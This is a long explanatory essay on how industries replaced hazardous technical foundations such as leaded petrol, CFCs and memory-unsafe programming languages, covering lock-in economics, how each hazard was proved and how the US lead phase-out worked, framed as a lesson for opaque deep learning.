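# How industries replaced hazardous technical foundations, and what this means for opaque deep learning

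## What it takes to replace a hazardous technical foundation

A technical foundation is a method, material or standard on which an industry builds most of its products. Leaded petrol was one for most of the twentieth century. Refineries blended it, carmakers designed engines around it, and filling stations nearly everywhere sold it. Programming languages are also foundations, as are the protocols (shared rules for exchanging messages) that connect computers on the internet. Some foundations turn out to be dangerous, and a few industries have given theirs up, usually over decades.

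Their experience bears on artificial intelligence because most current AI systems are built on deep learning, a foundation with a known weakness. In deep learning, a computer adjusts a very large set of numbers until the system's output fits its training. The resulting model may work very well, but it is opaque, which means people cannot read the learned numbers as an explanation of how it reached a result. Some researchers would prefer systems that are interpretable by design, so that people can follow how they reach a result without a separate explanation afterwards. Whether the AI industry could make that change is partly a technical question, but it also depends on costs, habits and rules. The older industries have left a record of how these three affected their own changes.

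Replacing a technical foundation takes more than repairing a product built on it. Suppose a web browser written in the programming language C has a flaw that lets an attacker read passwords from memory. The browser's maker corrects the faulty lines and sends out an update, and the flaw gets a CVE, its entry in the public catalogue of known software security flaws. But another programmer can still make the same mistake, because the language hasn't changed. Removing the source of the error means changing the language, along with the tools, shared libraries, programmers' skills and much of the old code that new code has to work with. Such replacements are slow even when a government insists on them. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced a phase-out of lead in petrol in November 1973 and didn't announce the final step until January 1996.

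### Four foundations and their replacements

**Leaded petrol.** Michigan Public (2021) recounts that General Motors researchers discovered in 1921 that a compound called tetraethyl lead improved engine performance. It stopped fuel from igniting at the wrong moment. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) reports in *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) that drivers began using it in 1922 and that almost all petrol contained lead by the 1970s. The exhaust contaminated air, soil and water. UNEP links it to heart disease, stroke and cancer, and cites studies suggesting that it lowered children's IQ by 5 to 10 points. Refiners replaced the lead by processing crude oil differently and using other additives. In 2002, 117 countries still used leaded petrol. Algeria, the last, stopped in July 2021. The change is complete for road vehicles, but many small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

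**CFCs.** Chlorofluorocarbons came on the market around 1930 as refrigerants that did not catch fire or poison people when they leaked. Earlier refrigerators had used ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which are toxic. But CFCs are so stable that they reach the stratosphere intact, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine that helps to destroy ozone, according to NOAA (2026), the US ocean and atmosphere agency. More ultraviolet light then reaches the ground, which UNEP says raises the risk of skin cancer, cataracts and crop damage. In 1987 governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty whose final deadline for ending ordinary CFC production was 2010. Manufacturers moved to HCFCs, which harm ozone less, and then to HFCs, which do not harm the ozone layer but warm the climate, so a 2016 amendment now cuts HFCs as well, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World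 Ozone Day 2026* (2026). UNEP (2022) reported that nearly 99% of banned ozone-depleting substances had been phased out. The treaty still does not restrict the use of such substances as raw material for other chemicals (Reimann and colleagues, 2026). NOAA expects the ozone layer to recover by later this century, although weather made the 2026 ozone hole the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring.

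**Memory-unsafe languages.** C dates from the early 1970s and C++ from the 1980s. Both give programmers direct control over a computer's memory, which makes programs fast and compact, and developers wrote most operating systems and browsers in them. That control also lets a faulty program read or write memory it should not touch, and attackers use such faults to steal data or take over machines. Memory-safe languages such as Java (1995) and Rust (first stable release in 2015) rule out most of these errors when the program is compiled or run. Much new code is memory-safe, but the transition has no end date, and a vast amount of old C and C++ is still in use.

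**Insecure internet protocols.** The protocols of the 1970s, 1980s and early 1990s were simple enough for almost any computer to join the network. Most sent messages unencrypted and could not reliably verify the sender, so attackers could read or alter traffic and impersonate other people. Secure replacements appeared from the mid-1990s, including HTTPS for web pages and SSH for logging in to distant machines. Browsers now load most web pages over HTTPS. Security for the systems that look up internet addresses and route traffic is much further behind, and nobody can say when the insecure protocols will be fully replaced.

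### Why a worse method can hold its place

Economists speak of lock-in when a method stays in use because others already use it, even where a better one exists. Paul David (1985) used the typewriter keyboard as the example in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*. Christopher Sholes arrived at a layout close to QWERTY while trying to stop his machine's typebars from jamming. At the start of the 1880s the United States had perhaps 5,000 such machines. Rival designs soon did without typebars, and some arranged the keys more sensibly, but by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

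David's explanation begins with touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and whose pioneers adapted it to QWERTY from the start. Typists' memory had to match the keyboard, so offices bought the machines typists knew, and typists learned the layout offices had. Each new QWERTY machine or typist made the layout more attractive to other typists and offices, which is called a network effect. Employers had little reason to pay for retraining, since a typist could take the new skill to another firm. Because rearranging keys cost less than retraining typists, the machines changed to suit the typists.

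Equipment that a firm has already paid for also discourages it from changing methods, though less strongly. Puffert's *Path Dependence*, a survey of the debate, treats this as the least interesting kind of persistence because it ends when the equipment wears out. A method can last far longer when its parts must fit each other. The railway engineer George Stephenson took his track gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches from a group of coal tramways near Newcastle. None of the early track or rolling stock is still in use, yet over half of the world's railway routes have that gauge, because each replacement part has to fit the existing rails or wheels.

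W. Brian Arthur generalized the idea in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In one of his examples, which Puffert reproduces, adopters arrive one after another and choose between two methods that both improve with use. The old method is worth 10 to its first adopter and 19 to someone who arrives after ninety others have chosen it. The new one is worth only 4 at first but 31 after ninety. The adopters' total payoff would be higher if they all took the new method, although the first thirty or so would each get less than from the old one. The first adopter compares 10 with 4 and takes the old method, and so does the next. The ninety-first also takes it, because it is now worth 19 and the new method, which nobody has tried, is still worth only 4.

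These numbers also show why Arthur thought lock-in was hard to undo with ordinary taxes and subsidies. A subsidy of more than 6 would have persuaded the first adopter to choose the new method, but the ninety-first needs more than 15, so a subsidy of 10 at that stage changes nothing. In an earlier version of the work, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) imagined an island where drivers may choose either side of the road. Once they all drive on one side, a small reward for using the other is unlikely to tempt anybody.

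The best-known critics, Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, disputed in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) that markets often stay stuck with a mistake that somebody could profitably correct, though they did not dispute that history matters. If the new method in Arthur's table had an owner, that owner could sell it below cost to the first adopters and recover the money later. If moving everyone would cost more than the benefit, staying put is efficient, even if it looks regrettable. They also cited ergonomic studies that gave the rival Dvorak keyboard layout an advantage of 2 to 6 percent at most. David had relied on US Navy experiments in which retraining paid for itself within ten days, but the critics showed that the evidence for such large gains was dubious.

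Puffert, who sides largely with David, replies that in most of the disputed cases nobody could foresee the later payoffs, so nobody could act on them. That seems right for new technologies, but it doesn't answer the critics' point about ownership. Sponsors do sometimes use increasing returns to their advantage. The Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur* quotes Eric Schmidt, then chief technology officer of Sun Microsystems, on Java, a memory-safe language: "We launched Java based on Arthur's ideas."

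The critics' remedy is weaker for hazards than for keyboards. A seller can charge typists for a faster layout because they benefit from it themselves. Drivers who switch to unleaded petrol get very little of the benefit. Most of it goes to people who breathe the air near the road and are not the seller's customers, so even a far-sighted owner of a better fuel would have trouble profiting from it. A dangerous foundation could therefore persist even if Liebowitz and Margolis are right about every keyboard and videotape.

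### When a firm switches

The notes *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* put the bare condition for leaving a locked-in technology in one line: the present value of the gain has to exceed the switching cost. With a hazard it helps to split both sides further. A firm switches when

C + S < H + P + G

where every term covers the same period and

- C is the switching cost, the one-off expense of new equipment, redesign, retraining and testing;
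- S is the substitute premium, meaning how much more the new method costs to run, or how much less it can do, once the switch is over;
- H is the harm from the old method that the firm itself bears;
- P is the penalty for staying, such as a fine, a tax, a damages award or the loss of the right to sell;
- G is the commercial gain from moving.

A drop-in substitute, one that works in existing equipment with little or no redesign, brings C close to zero.

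Alder and Birch are imaginary refrigerator makers. Alder is about to build a new factory and sells to customers who will pay extra for a safer product. Birch has a factory with years of use left and competes on price. The invented figures are in millions of dollars over ten years and ignore interest.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Switching cost (C) | 40 | 90 |
| Substitute premium (S) | 20 | 30 |
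| Harm the firm bears (H) | 10 | 10 |
| Penalty for staying (P) | 0 | 0 |
| Commercial gain (G) | 65 | 20 |
| Firm's balance if it switches | +15 | −90 |
| Harm to outsiders if it stays | 300 | 300 |

Alder would switch without a penalty because it would spend 60 million to get back 75 million. Birch would spend 120 million to get back 30 million, so it would switch only if the penalty for staying came to more than 90 million. A charge of 10 million a year would be enough.

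The harm to outsiders, in the bottom row, plays no part in either decision. If it rose from 300 million to 3 billion, none of Birch's own entries would change. For society as a whole, the switch is clearly worthwhile, since it costs 120 million and prevents 310 million in harm, even before counting any commercial gain. But 300 million of that harm falls on people who neither own Birch nor buy from it. If Birch's managers counted it anyway and switched, the firm would be 90 million worse off than a competitor that ignored it. The harm to outsiders affects the decision only if something changes Birch's own entries. A law can do that by raising P. Customers can do it through G, if they learn of the harm and care enough to pay.

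A rule can also be much milder if it takes effect when firms need to replace equipment anyway, rather than forcing them to scrap working machines. Suppose Birch's machinery wears out and the firm has to spend 60 on replacing it whatever it decides. The extra cost of switching is then 30 instead of 90, the shortfall drops to 30, and a charge of 4 million a year is enough. Regulators can also let firms trade permits, so that those with low switching costs switch first.

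The terms can change over time. S usually falls as more firms buy the substitute and its makers learn to produce it more cheaply. For a protocol, G may be close to zero until enough other firms have switched, so each firm waits until adoption reaches its own threshold. Firms also lobby over P, mostly to keep it low, but a producer with a good substitute to sell may come to want it higher. This is one possible explanation for DuPont's change of position on CFCs. H and P are both guesses until someone has proved the hazard.

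### Switches that stalled

Leaded petrol and CFCs are famous because industries replaced them, so anyone who looks for lessons in them starts with a biased sample. Even if every success had an affordable substitute, we could conclude that the substitute made the difference only if the failures lacked one, and less has been written about failures. Including unsafe programming languages and insecure protocols corrects this bias a little, because industries have not finished replacing them.

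Aviation fuel is a better check, because the hazard is the same compound that refiners removed from car petrol. Piston-engined aircraft in the United States still depend on a leaded fuel, 100LL. The EPA determined in October 2023 that lead from aircraft engines contributes to air pollution that may endanger public health, according to the National Academies' *Understanding the Transition to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026). In July 2026, thirty years after the EPA's final step in removing lead from road petrol, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a plan to move the piston fleet to unleaded fuel by 2030. It was still testing three candidate fuels for performance and compatibility (FAA, 2026). The pilots' association AOPA reported in *FAA refines unleaded fuel transition framework* that a drop-in replacement for 100LL was "not feasible".

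So neither evidence of harm nor decades of unleaded motoring were enough to get lead out of aviation fuel. A new fuel has to win approval for the aircraft that will burn it, which keeps C high, and for airports P favors keeping leaded fuel. To prevent gaps in supply, the FAA requires airports that have taken federal grants to keep offering leaded 100LL until safe unleaded alternatives for the whole fleet are widely available.

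## How each hazard was proved

With lead and CFCs, governments acted before the best evidence was available. The US Public Health Service received a warning about leaded petrol in 1922, but the first convincing evidence that ordinary exposure lowered children's test scores came in 1979. By then the EPA had limited lead in petrol on health grounds. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol thirteen years after the first theory that CFCs damaged ozone, while scientists were still flying the missions that confirmed the cause. Programmers never doubted that memory errors in software were dangerous, but they lacked a count of how many serious flaws these errors caused.

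### Lead in petrol

The 1922 warning came from William Mansfield Clark, a chemistry professor, who thought lead dust from exhausts would probably hang over busy streets. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) describes the response. An assistant surgeon general wanted experiments, but the head of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year and suggested relying on industry for data. When the Surgeon General asked DuPont about safety, Thomas Midgley of General Motors (GM), whose team had discovered the additive, admitted that nobody had done any experiments. The companies were still confident that the average street would have too little lead to detect.

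GM then paid the US Bureau of Mines to test exhaust on animals. A later version of the contract required the bureau to submit its papers to the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, for "comment, criticism, and approval". The bureau was still working when lead poisoning killed five of the 49 workers in Standard Oil's tetraethyl lead plant at Bayway, New Jersey, between 26 and 30 October 1924, and left 35 with tremors, hallucinations or other severe symptoms. *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005) gives a higher count of seven deaths at Bayway, and at least twelve at two other plants. New York City, Philadelphia and many other places banned leaded petrol. The day after the fifth death, the bureau announced that it saw little danger to the public. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, an authority on industrial poisons, was among the critics who pointed out that the bureau had kept the animals' cages well ventilated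 and had not let lead dust build up.

The deaths proved that the concentrated additive could kill the people who made it, but not that exhaust from the diluted fuel could harm people in the street. The companies based their defense on that difference.

The Surgeon General called a conference in Washington on 20 May 1925. Robert Kehoe, a physician GM had hired the year before, promised there that sales of the fuel would stop immediately if anyone could show "an actual hazard" to the public. Until then, he argued, nobody should discard such a useful product "on the basis of opinion". Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, regards this as the rule that governed lead for the next four decades. The medical director of a New York hospital that had treated 39 Bayway workers concluded instead that the fuel should stay off the market until someone proved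 it harmless, because some of those patients were excreting lead even though a physical examination found nothing wrong with them.

Most of the public health experts accepted Kehoe's rule, according to Rosner and Markowitz. They had some grounds for doing so. Leaded petrol had been on sale for 27 months, city health statistics showed nothing alarming, and many people believed that oil was running short. But the rule could protect the public only if someone without a stake in the answer kept looking for harm.

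A publicly funded committee of medical experts spent a few months examining 252 men. It compared 77 drivers and 57 garage or filling-station workers who used leaded petrol with 36 drivers and 21 garage workers who did not, and with 61 men from factories where lead dust was a known danger. In January 1926 the committee reported that it saw "no good grounds" for a ban. But its members knew that such a short study could detect little, so they warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease and urged the government to continue the research. Kehoe advised that the industry should pay for it instead, and the Public Health Service agreed.

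Kehoe then dominated the field for forty years. The lead industry built and equipped his laboratory, financed most of its research and paid his salary, apart from one dollar a year from the University of Cincinnati. Kovarik summarizes Kehoe's case as four claims: people absorb lead naturally, their bodies can cope with it, it does no harm below a certain threshold, and the public's exposure is far below that threshold. Kehoe put the threshold for adults at 80 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood (µg/dL). To find it, the laboratory had people eat or breathe measured amounts of lead for months or years, and looked for effects that a physical examination would reveal. This method could not have detected slightly slower learning in a child. In their review of the history of childhood lead poisoning, Bellinger and Bellinger add that disease without symptoms was a new idea at the time, and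 that most of the affected families had little political or economic power.

To show that lead in the body was natural, Kehoe had to find it in people whom industry had not exposed. His first comparison group was workers at GM's additive plant in Dayton who did not handle the additive. When critics objected, he tested villagers outside Mexico City, but they cooked in and ate from pottery that contained lead. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998) describes both mistakes. Herbert Needleman was a psychiatrist, not a neutral historian, and the industry later fought his own lead research.

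Clair Patterson, a geochemist at Caltech, ran into the same contamination while using meteorites to date the Earth. Lead was in the laboratory's air, water and chemicals. Patterson built a laboratory with filtered air and purified reagents, and in 1965 estimated that Americans carried up to 100 times as much lead as their preindustrial ancestors, according to Caltech. Patterson's samples eventually included Greenland ice, mummies from before the Iron Age and deep-water tuna. They showed that the levels Kehoe called normal were typical but not natural, and that Kehoe had never studied an unexposed person.

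Kehoe, one of the journal's reviewers, recommended publishing Patterson's 1965 paper so that others could demolish it. Patterson soon lost research contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute. At Senate hearings in 1966, Kehoe testified that there was "not the slightest evidence" that ordinary people had taken in more lead from the air since 1937. Patterson replied that a separate monitoring network had recorded rising lead levels in the air of Kehoe's own city, and that harm increased gradually with the dose rather than starting at a threshold.

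Patterson had measured exposure but not illness. Bridbord and Hanson, who drafted the EPA's limit of December 1973, describe that work in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (2009). The agency thought Patterson was probably right, but it could not link his findings to particular amounts of lead in petrol, and it feared that a successful attack on one scientist would defeat the rule. It relied instead on newer evidence that lead built up in dirt and dust near busy roads and that children exposed to such dust had more lead in their blood. Ethyl sued. Three appeals judges set the limit aside, but the full court restored it in March 1976 because the Clean Air Act was precautionary and did not require proof of actual harm. This change in the law ended Kehoe's rule three years before anyone produced the kind of data it required.

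Those data came from children's teeth, which keep a better record of past exposure than blood does. In *Deficits in psychologic and classroom performance of children* (1979), Needleman and colleagues compared 58 children who had high levels of lead in their dentine, the hard tissue under the enamel, with 100 whose levels were low. High meant at least 27 parts per million and low meant less than 5.1, according to The Pump Handle, a public health blog. Even the high doses were too low to cause symptoms that a doctor would have diagnosed, but the high-lead children scored about 4.5 points lower on average on an IQ test and did worse on measures of speech processing and attention. None of 39 other variables explained the differences. Teachers also rated the behavior of all 2,146 children whose teeth the team had analyzed, and problems became more common as lead increased.

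Like all such comparisons, the study could not rule out that children with more lead differed from others in ways that nobody measured. The psychologists Claire Ernhart and Sandra Scarr also objected to how the team had excluded some children and adjusted for other influences. Two later accusations against Needleman himself did not hold up. Kovarik, who takes Needleman's side, reports that a scientist working with the lead industry accused him in 1982 of manipulating data, and that the idea for a federal misconduct inquiry in 1991 came from a law firm representing Ethyl.

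One study of 158 children could not have settled the matter, but later research did. *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures* (2005) describes studies from several countries that linked more lead with lower IQ and found no threshold. A much larger study, *Early-Life Low Lead Levels and Academic Achievement in Childhood and Adolescence* (2025), analysed more than 560,000 yearly maths scores from children with less than 3.5 µg/dL of lead in their blood, under a twentieth of Kehoe's threshold. Even among these children, each additional microgram per decilitre was associated with a score about half a percentile point lower.

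Researchers still had to show how much of the lead in people's bodies came from petrol. A national health survey happened to run from 1976 to 1980, while the use of leaded petrol was falling, and laboratories analyzed blood from 9,933 participants, according to LEAD Action News. Joseph Annest and colleagues found that average blood lead had dropped by 37%, or 5.4 µg/dL. Lead in petrol fell by half over the same years, according to a summary by the Cry Wolf Project (1983). Differences in age, income or region did not explain the drop, and changes in diet or exposure to paint were unlikely to. Turin provided more direct evidence. Petrol there had contained lead from the Australian mine at Broken Hill, which has a distinctive mix of isotopes (atoms of one element with different weights). After 1979 that isotopic signature weakened by 30% in residents' blood, which suggests that petrol had supplied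 roughly 30% of the lead in their bodies.

Bridbord and Hanson note that researchers could not have identified harm at the lowest levels before the phase-out began, because virtually every American child had more than 10 µg/dL of lead in their blood and there was nobody to compare them with. The first limit thus helped produce the evidence for later ones, including the EPA's 1985 cost-benefit analysis.

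### CFCs and the ozone layer

Nobody had seen any damage to the ozone layer when Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, predicted it in 1974. Ozone is a molecule of three oxygen atoms (O₃). Ultraviolet light in the stratosphere splits ordinary oxygen (O₂) into single atoms, which join other O₂ molecules to form ozone, while other reactions turn ozone back into O₂. Molina and Rowland realized that CFCs would speed up the losses. For CFC-12, a common refrigerant, the steps are:

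1. CF₂Cl₂ + ultraviolet light → CF₂Cl + Cl
2. Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
3. ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Step 1 happens only at that height because the ultraviolet light that can break the molecule hardly reaches the air below. Steps 2 and 3 together turn one ozone molecule and one free oxygen atom into two molecules of O₂. Step 3 releases the chlorine atom unchanged, so it can repeat step 2. A single chlorine atom could destroy as many as 100,000 ozone molecules, according to *Stratospheric ozone, global warming, and the principle of unintended consequences* (2013). Molina and Rowland calculated that CFCs might stay in the air for 40 to 150 years, so the damage would continue long after production stopped. They estimated that releasing a million tons a year would eventually remove 7 to 13% of the ozone.

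DuPont, the largest producer, answered much as Kehoe had in 1925. It promised to stop making the chemicals if credible research showed a significant threat, and asked Congress to wait two or three years for the results. Nineteen companies formed a research panel that eventually spent at least $20 million. But this money went to academic and government laboratories around the world, and governments paid for their own assessments and monitoring, so no single laboratory controlled the evidence on ozone as Kehoe's had on lead.

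For a while the evidence seemed to favor the producers. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, recount that the EPA proposed in 1980 to extend its controls beyond spray cans after a National Academy of Sciences report had predicted a 16% loss of ozone. In the early 1980s the Academy's estimates fell to between 2 and 4%, because chemists had remeasured how fast some of the reactions ran and the models' results depended heavily on those speeds. The case for action weakened, the new Reagan administration was reluctant to regulate, and DuPont stopped funding its search for alternatives. But the low estimates assumed that CFC releases would stay constant. In 1984 Michael Prather and colleagues calculated that if emissions grew by 3% a year, losses might exceed 15% by the middle of the 21st century.

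By then, instruments in Antarctica had already recorded a worse ozone loss. In October 1981, ozone over several research stations was 20% lower than expected. Joseph Farman, who headed the British team, assumed that the instrument at its Halley Bay station was faulty. A Japanese scientist reported low readings in 1984 without recognizing their importance, and a NASA satellite had also recorded them. In May 1985, Farman and two colleagues published a record showing heavy losses every Antarctic spring since at least 1981. They blamed CFCs, although they had no proof of the cause.

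The models had missed the hole because they left out reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles. Most chlorine in the stratosphere is locked up in hydrogen chloride (HCl) and chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂), which do not attack ozone. In 1986 Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed that the two react with each other on the icy clouds of the Antarctic winter:

HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

When the sun returns in spring, it splits the Cl₂ into chlorine atoms, and ozone falls within weeks.

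Other scientists suspected natural changes in temperature or air circulation. Researchers could test between the two explanations by measuring chlorine monoxide (ClO), the product of step 2. If chlorine was responsible, ClO should be plentiful where ozone was disappearing. Four American teams took measurements from the ground in 1986, and their results pointed to chlorine but were not conclusive. In August and September 1987, NASA's research aircraft flew into the hole and found large amounts of ClO where ozone was low. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September, before the scientists announced those results.

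Maxwell and Briscoe regard the ozone hole as a political trigger, even if it was not a scientific one. It held the public's attention, which a decline of a few percent over many decades had not. It wasn't the only influence on industry, since DuPont reached its own warning in a 1986 internal assessment using ordinary models and rising CFC sales. But nobody would have known about the hole without routine monitoring, which the British began at Halley Bay in 1957 for an international study of the Earth, long before anyone worried about CFCs. Patterson likewise discovered lead contamination while trying to determine the age of the Earth.

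### Memory errors in software

The danger of memory errors has been public knowledge since at least November 1988, when the graduate student Robert Morris released a program that disabled thousands of computers. One way it spread was by sending a network service more text than would fit in the memory set aside for it. The excess overwrote neighboring memory and made the machine run Morris's instructions. Administrators fixed the flaw and the US government funded an emergency response team, but programmers kept writing in C, the language that had allowed the error.

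Thirty years later, Microsoft and Google measured how many of their security flaws were memory errors. Matt Miller, a Microsoft security engineer, reported in February 2019 that memory errors made up about 70% of the flaws the company fixed in its security updates each year, and that the share had barely changed since 2006. In 2020, Google's engineers reported that memory errors also made up about 70% of 912 high or critical severity bugs since 2015 in Chromium, the code on which the Chrome browser is built. Half of those memory errors were use-after-free bugs, in which a program gives back a piece of memory it no longer needs but keeps its address. If an attacker then puts data there, the program treats that data as its own when it uses the old address.

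Both products consist mostly of C and C++, and the counts show that in such software memory errors account for most of the serious flaws that people find and fix. The counts do not cover undiscovered flaws. Security teams use automatic tools that feed a program random input until it crashes, and these tools are much better at catching memory errors than at detecting, say, a skipped password check. Still, attackers seem to favor memory errors. Of the 58 previously unknown flaws that another Google team knew attackers had exploited in 2021, 39 were memory errors.

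The steady share over twelve years does not prove that Microsoft's precautions failed. If a product has 100 serious flaws a year, 70 of them memory errors, and better testing halves every kind of flaw, then 35 of the remaining 50 are memory errors, which is still 70%. A safe language would not necessarily remove 70% of the danger either, since programmers can make new mistakes while rewriting old code, and an attacker with a stolen password may not need a flaw at all. A better test is to follow one product while its language changes, as Google has done with Android since 2019.

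The companies produced these numbers voluntarily, counting flaws in their own products at their own expense. They may have done so partly because the flaws also harm the software maker, which has to keep paying engineers to repair them. No law required Microsoft to prove that C++ was safe, but its critics did not have to prove that it caused a disputed illness. In November 2022 the US National Security Agency cited both companies' figures when it urged developers to move to memory-safe languages. Developers faced no penalty for ignoring this advice.

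## How lead was removed from petrol

Lead was in petrol only because refiners added it, so they could eliminate it by stopping, provided they found a substitute.

Refiners added tetraethyl lead to petrol to raise its octane, a measure of how well a fuel resists igniting too early. A petrol engine compresses fuel and air before a spark ignites the mixture. Compressing the mixture more gets more power from the same fuel, but if the octane is too low, part of the mixture ignites by itself. This causes a knocking sound and can damage the engine. Tetraethyl lead was the cheapest way to prevent knocking. It made high-octane fuel so cheap that carmakers built engines that needed it, so refiners could not simply go back to the fuel they had sold before 1922.

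### Where the octane came from

Octane depends largely on the shape of the fuel's molecules. Long straight chains of carbon atoms knock easily, while branched chains and rings resist knocking. Refiners could therefore make up for the octane lost with lead by changing the molecules. Reforming turns straight chains into rings, and isomerization turns straight chains of five or six carbon atoms into branched ones. Alkylation joins small molecules into larger branched ones, and catalytic cracking breaks heavy oil into molecules of the right size for petrol. Alternatively, refiners could mix in a high-octane substance such as ethanol or MTBE, which later contaminated groundwater.

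At first, refiners mostly ran their existing reformers and crackers harder. Kerr and Newell (2001), in *Policy-Induced Technology Adoption*, cite projections that isomerization would replace about 40% of the octane lost in the steepest lead cuts, from 1985 to 1988. Additives would replace about a third, and alkylation, cracking and reforming most of the rest.

A refinery that lacked the equipment could not simply swap these methods in for lead. A reformer was a major investment and used a lot of energy. An isomerization unit was cheaper, starting at about $2.6 million in 1986 for one that could handle 5,000 barrels a day. Spread over every liter sold, though, the cost was only half a cent to two cents per liter, according to EPA's *Implementer's Guide to Phasing Out Lead in Gasoline*, written in 1999 for officials in other countries. Most drivers could switch to unleaded petrol with little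 change, so refiners mainly bore the cost of switching.

### Catalytic converters

The first pressure to remove lead from petrol came from a law about other pollutants. The Clean Air Act of 1970 set a 1975 deadline for cutting certain car emissions by 90%. General Motors, whose researchers had discovered the lead additive, decided to meet the deadline with catalytic converters, and other carmakers followed. In a converter, hot exhaust passes over platinum, which helps turn carbon monoxide and unburned fuel into carbon dioxide and water. Lead in the exhaust makes the platinum useless, so cars with converters needed unleaded petrol. Gorman and Solomon (2002), in *The Origins and Practice of Emissions Trading*, argue that General Motors' decision doomed leaded petrol in the United States.

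Lock-in might still have kept leaded petrol in use for a while. Nobody would buy a car that needed unleaded petrol if filling stations didn't sell it, and stations had no reason to sell it before there were cars that needed it. The EPA solved this by setting dates for both the fuel and the cars. From July 1974, all but the smallest retailers had to offer unleaded petrol. Catalytic converters became standard with the 1975 model year, and cars that had them were required to have a filler inlet too narrow for a leaded nozzle. After that, demand for leaded petrol fell nearly every time someone replaced an old car with a new one.

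Some refiners saw a market in this. In 1971, before the EPA had set the date, Cities Service announced a large new reformer for its refinery in Lake Charles, Louisiana, and several other companies soon made similar announcements. Others predicted disaster, and Cochran's *There They Go Again*, written for the campaign group Environmental Defense Fund, collects some of the warnings. One additive maker advertised in 1973 that taking out the lead would waste a million barrels of oil a day, and Phillips Petroleum estimated in 1974 that refiners would have to invest $8 to $15 billion.

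Despite the narrow inlet, some drivers still put leaded petrol in cars that needed unleaded. A 1983 EPA survey of cars on the road found that this had happened to about 15.5% of such cars, up from 13.5% a year earlier. *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline*, by the EPA economists Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues (1985), called this misfueling. It poisoned the converter, after which a recent car gave off about six times as much unburned fuel and four times as much carbon monoxide. Drivers were tempted because leaded petrol was about 7 cents a gallon cheaper at the pump, although it was less than 2 cents cheaper to make.

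### The first limits, and the refiners who defended them

The converter rules applied to new cars and the stations that served them, while separate rules limited how much lead refiners could use. The EPA issued its limit in December 1973, and Ethyl fought it in court until 1976. The limit applied to the average lead content of all the petrol a refinery made, leaded and unleaded together. After several postponements, it took effect in October 1979. Large refineries had to meet a limit of 0.5 grams of lead per gallon, or 0.8 for the first year if they were expanding their unleaded output. The smallest refineries were allowed 2.65.

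A pooled average encouraged refiners to make more unleaded petrol, but it also let them put more lead in each leaded gallon as sales of leaded fuel fell. A refinery that made half its petrol without lead could put 1 gram in each leaded gallon and still average 0.5 grams per gallon. Once three-quarters of its petrol was unleaded, it could put in 2 grams.

In August 1981 the Reagan administration announced that it would review the limits, and it was widely expected to weaken them. Most refiners supported that at first. The additive makers argued that the rules were unnecessary because lead was disappearing from petrol anyway. Small refineries needed relief most, since they usually lacked the equipment to replace the octane that lead provided. About 60% of American refineries counted as small, partly because federal controls on oil prices had favored them in the 1970s and encouraged new ones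 to open. Those controls ended in 1981, and the looser lead limits for small refineries were due to end soon afterwards.

Then several large refiners came out in favour of the lead limits. Loeb, in *Leading the Charge*, asks why companies that had opposed lead rules since the 1920s would turn down deregulation just when they could have had it. One reason was that the public firmly opposed weakening the rules. The other was that some refiners had already spent money they could not recover on capacity to make unleaded petrol. If the EPA dropped the limits, competitors that had not made this investment could keep using cheap lead and undercut them. Once a firm has switched, a penalty for staying with the old method falls only on its competitors, so these refiners had a commercial reason to want the limits kept and the exemptions for small refineries removed.

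New evidence from the Centers for Disease Control in 1982 also made it harder for the administration to weaken the lead rules, and in October the EPA tightened them instead. From November, leaded petrol could contain an average of at most 1.1 grams of lead per gallon. Counting only leaded gallons removed the flaw in the pooled average. Small refineries challenged the rules but won only short delays, and by July 1983 they faced the same limit as other refineries.

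The small refineries did get one concession. For a time, they could exceed the limit on lead by buying the unused allowance of refineries that stayed below it. *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers, 2003) describes this as the solution to a political dilemma. Large refiners got something to sell, small ones got more time, and the administration could say it had used a market. Loeb thinks winning this agreement mattered more than the money trading saved. That seems plausible, since EPA analysts had suggested trading earlier and found little support for it.

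### How trading and banking worked

Two hypothetical refineries, Cedar and Elm, each make 100 million gallons of leaded petrol in one quarter of 1984. Under the limit of 1.1 grams a gallon, each may use 110 million grams of lead. Elm wants to use 120 million, because replacing the last 10 million would cost it 1.4 cents a gram, or $140,000. Cedar has better equipment and can replace lead for 0.4 cents a gram. So Elm buys from Cedar the right to use another 10 million grams, at 0.8 cents a gram, for $80,000. Cedar cuts its use to 100 million grams, which costs it $40,000. Elm is $60,000 better off and Cedar $40,000. Together they still use 220 million grams, the total the limit allows.

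Until 1985, permits expired at the end of the quarter. The EPA then lowered the limit to 0.5 grams a gallon from July 1985 and 0.1 from January 1986, and allowed refineries to bank unused permits from 1985 for use in 1986 and 1987. Suppose that early in 1985, while the limit is still 1.1, Cedar cuts the lead in its petrol to 0.7 grams a gallon and banks 40 million grams. In 1986 each refinery may use only 10 million grams a quarter. Elm still needs 30 million, so it buys 20 million a quarter from Cedar's bank. At 4 cents a gram this costs $800,000 a quarter, and the bank is empty after six months. A full year of such purchases would cost more than a small isomerization unit, so Elm has a good reason to install one during those six months. Banking doesn't change the total amount of lead, because Cedar's early reduction offsets Elm's extra use in 1986.

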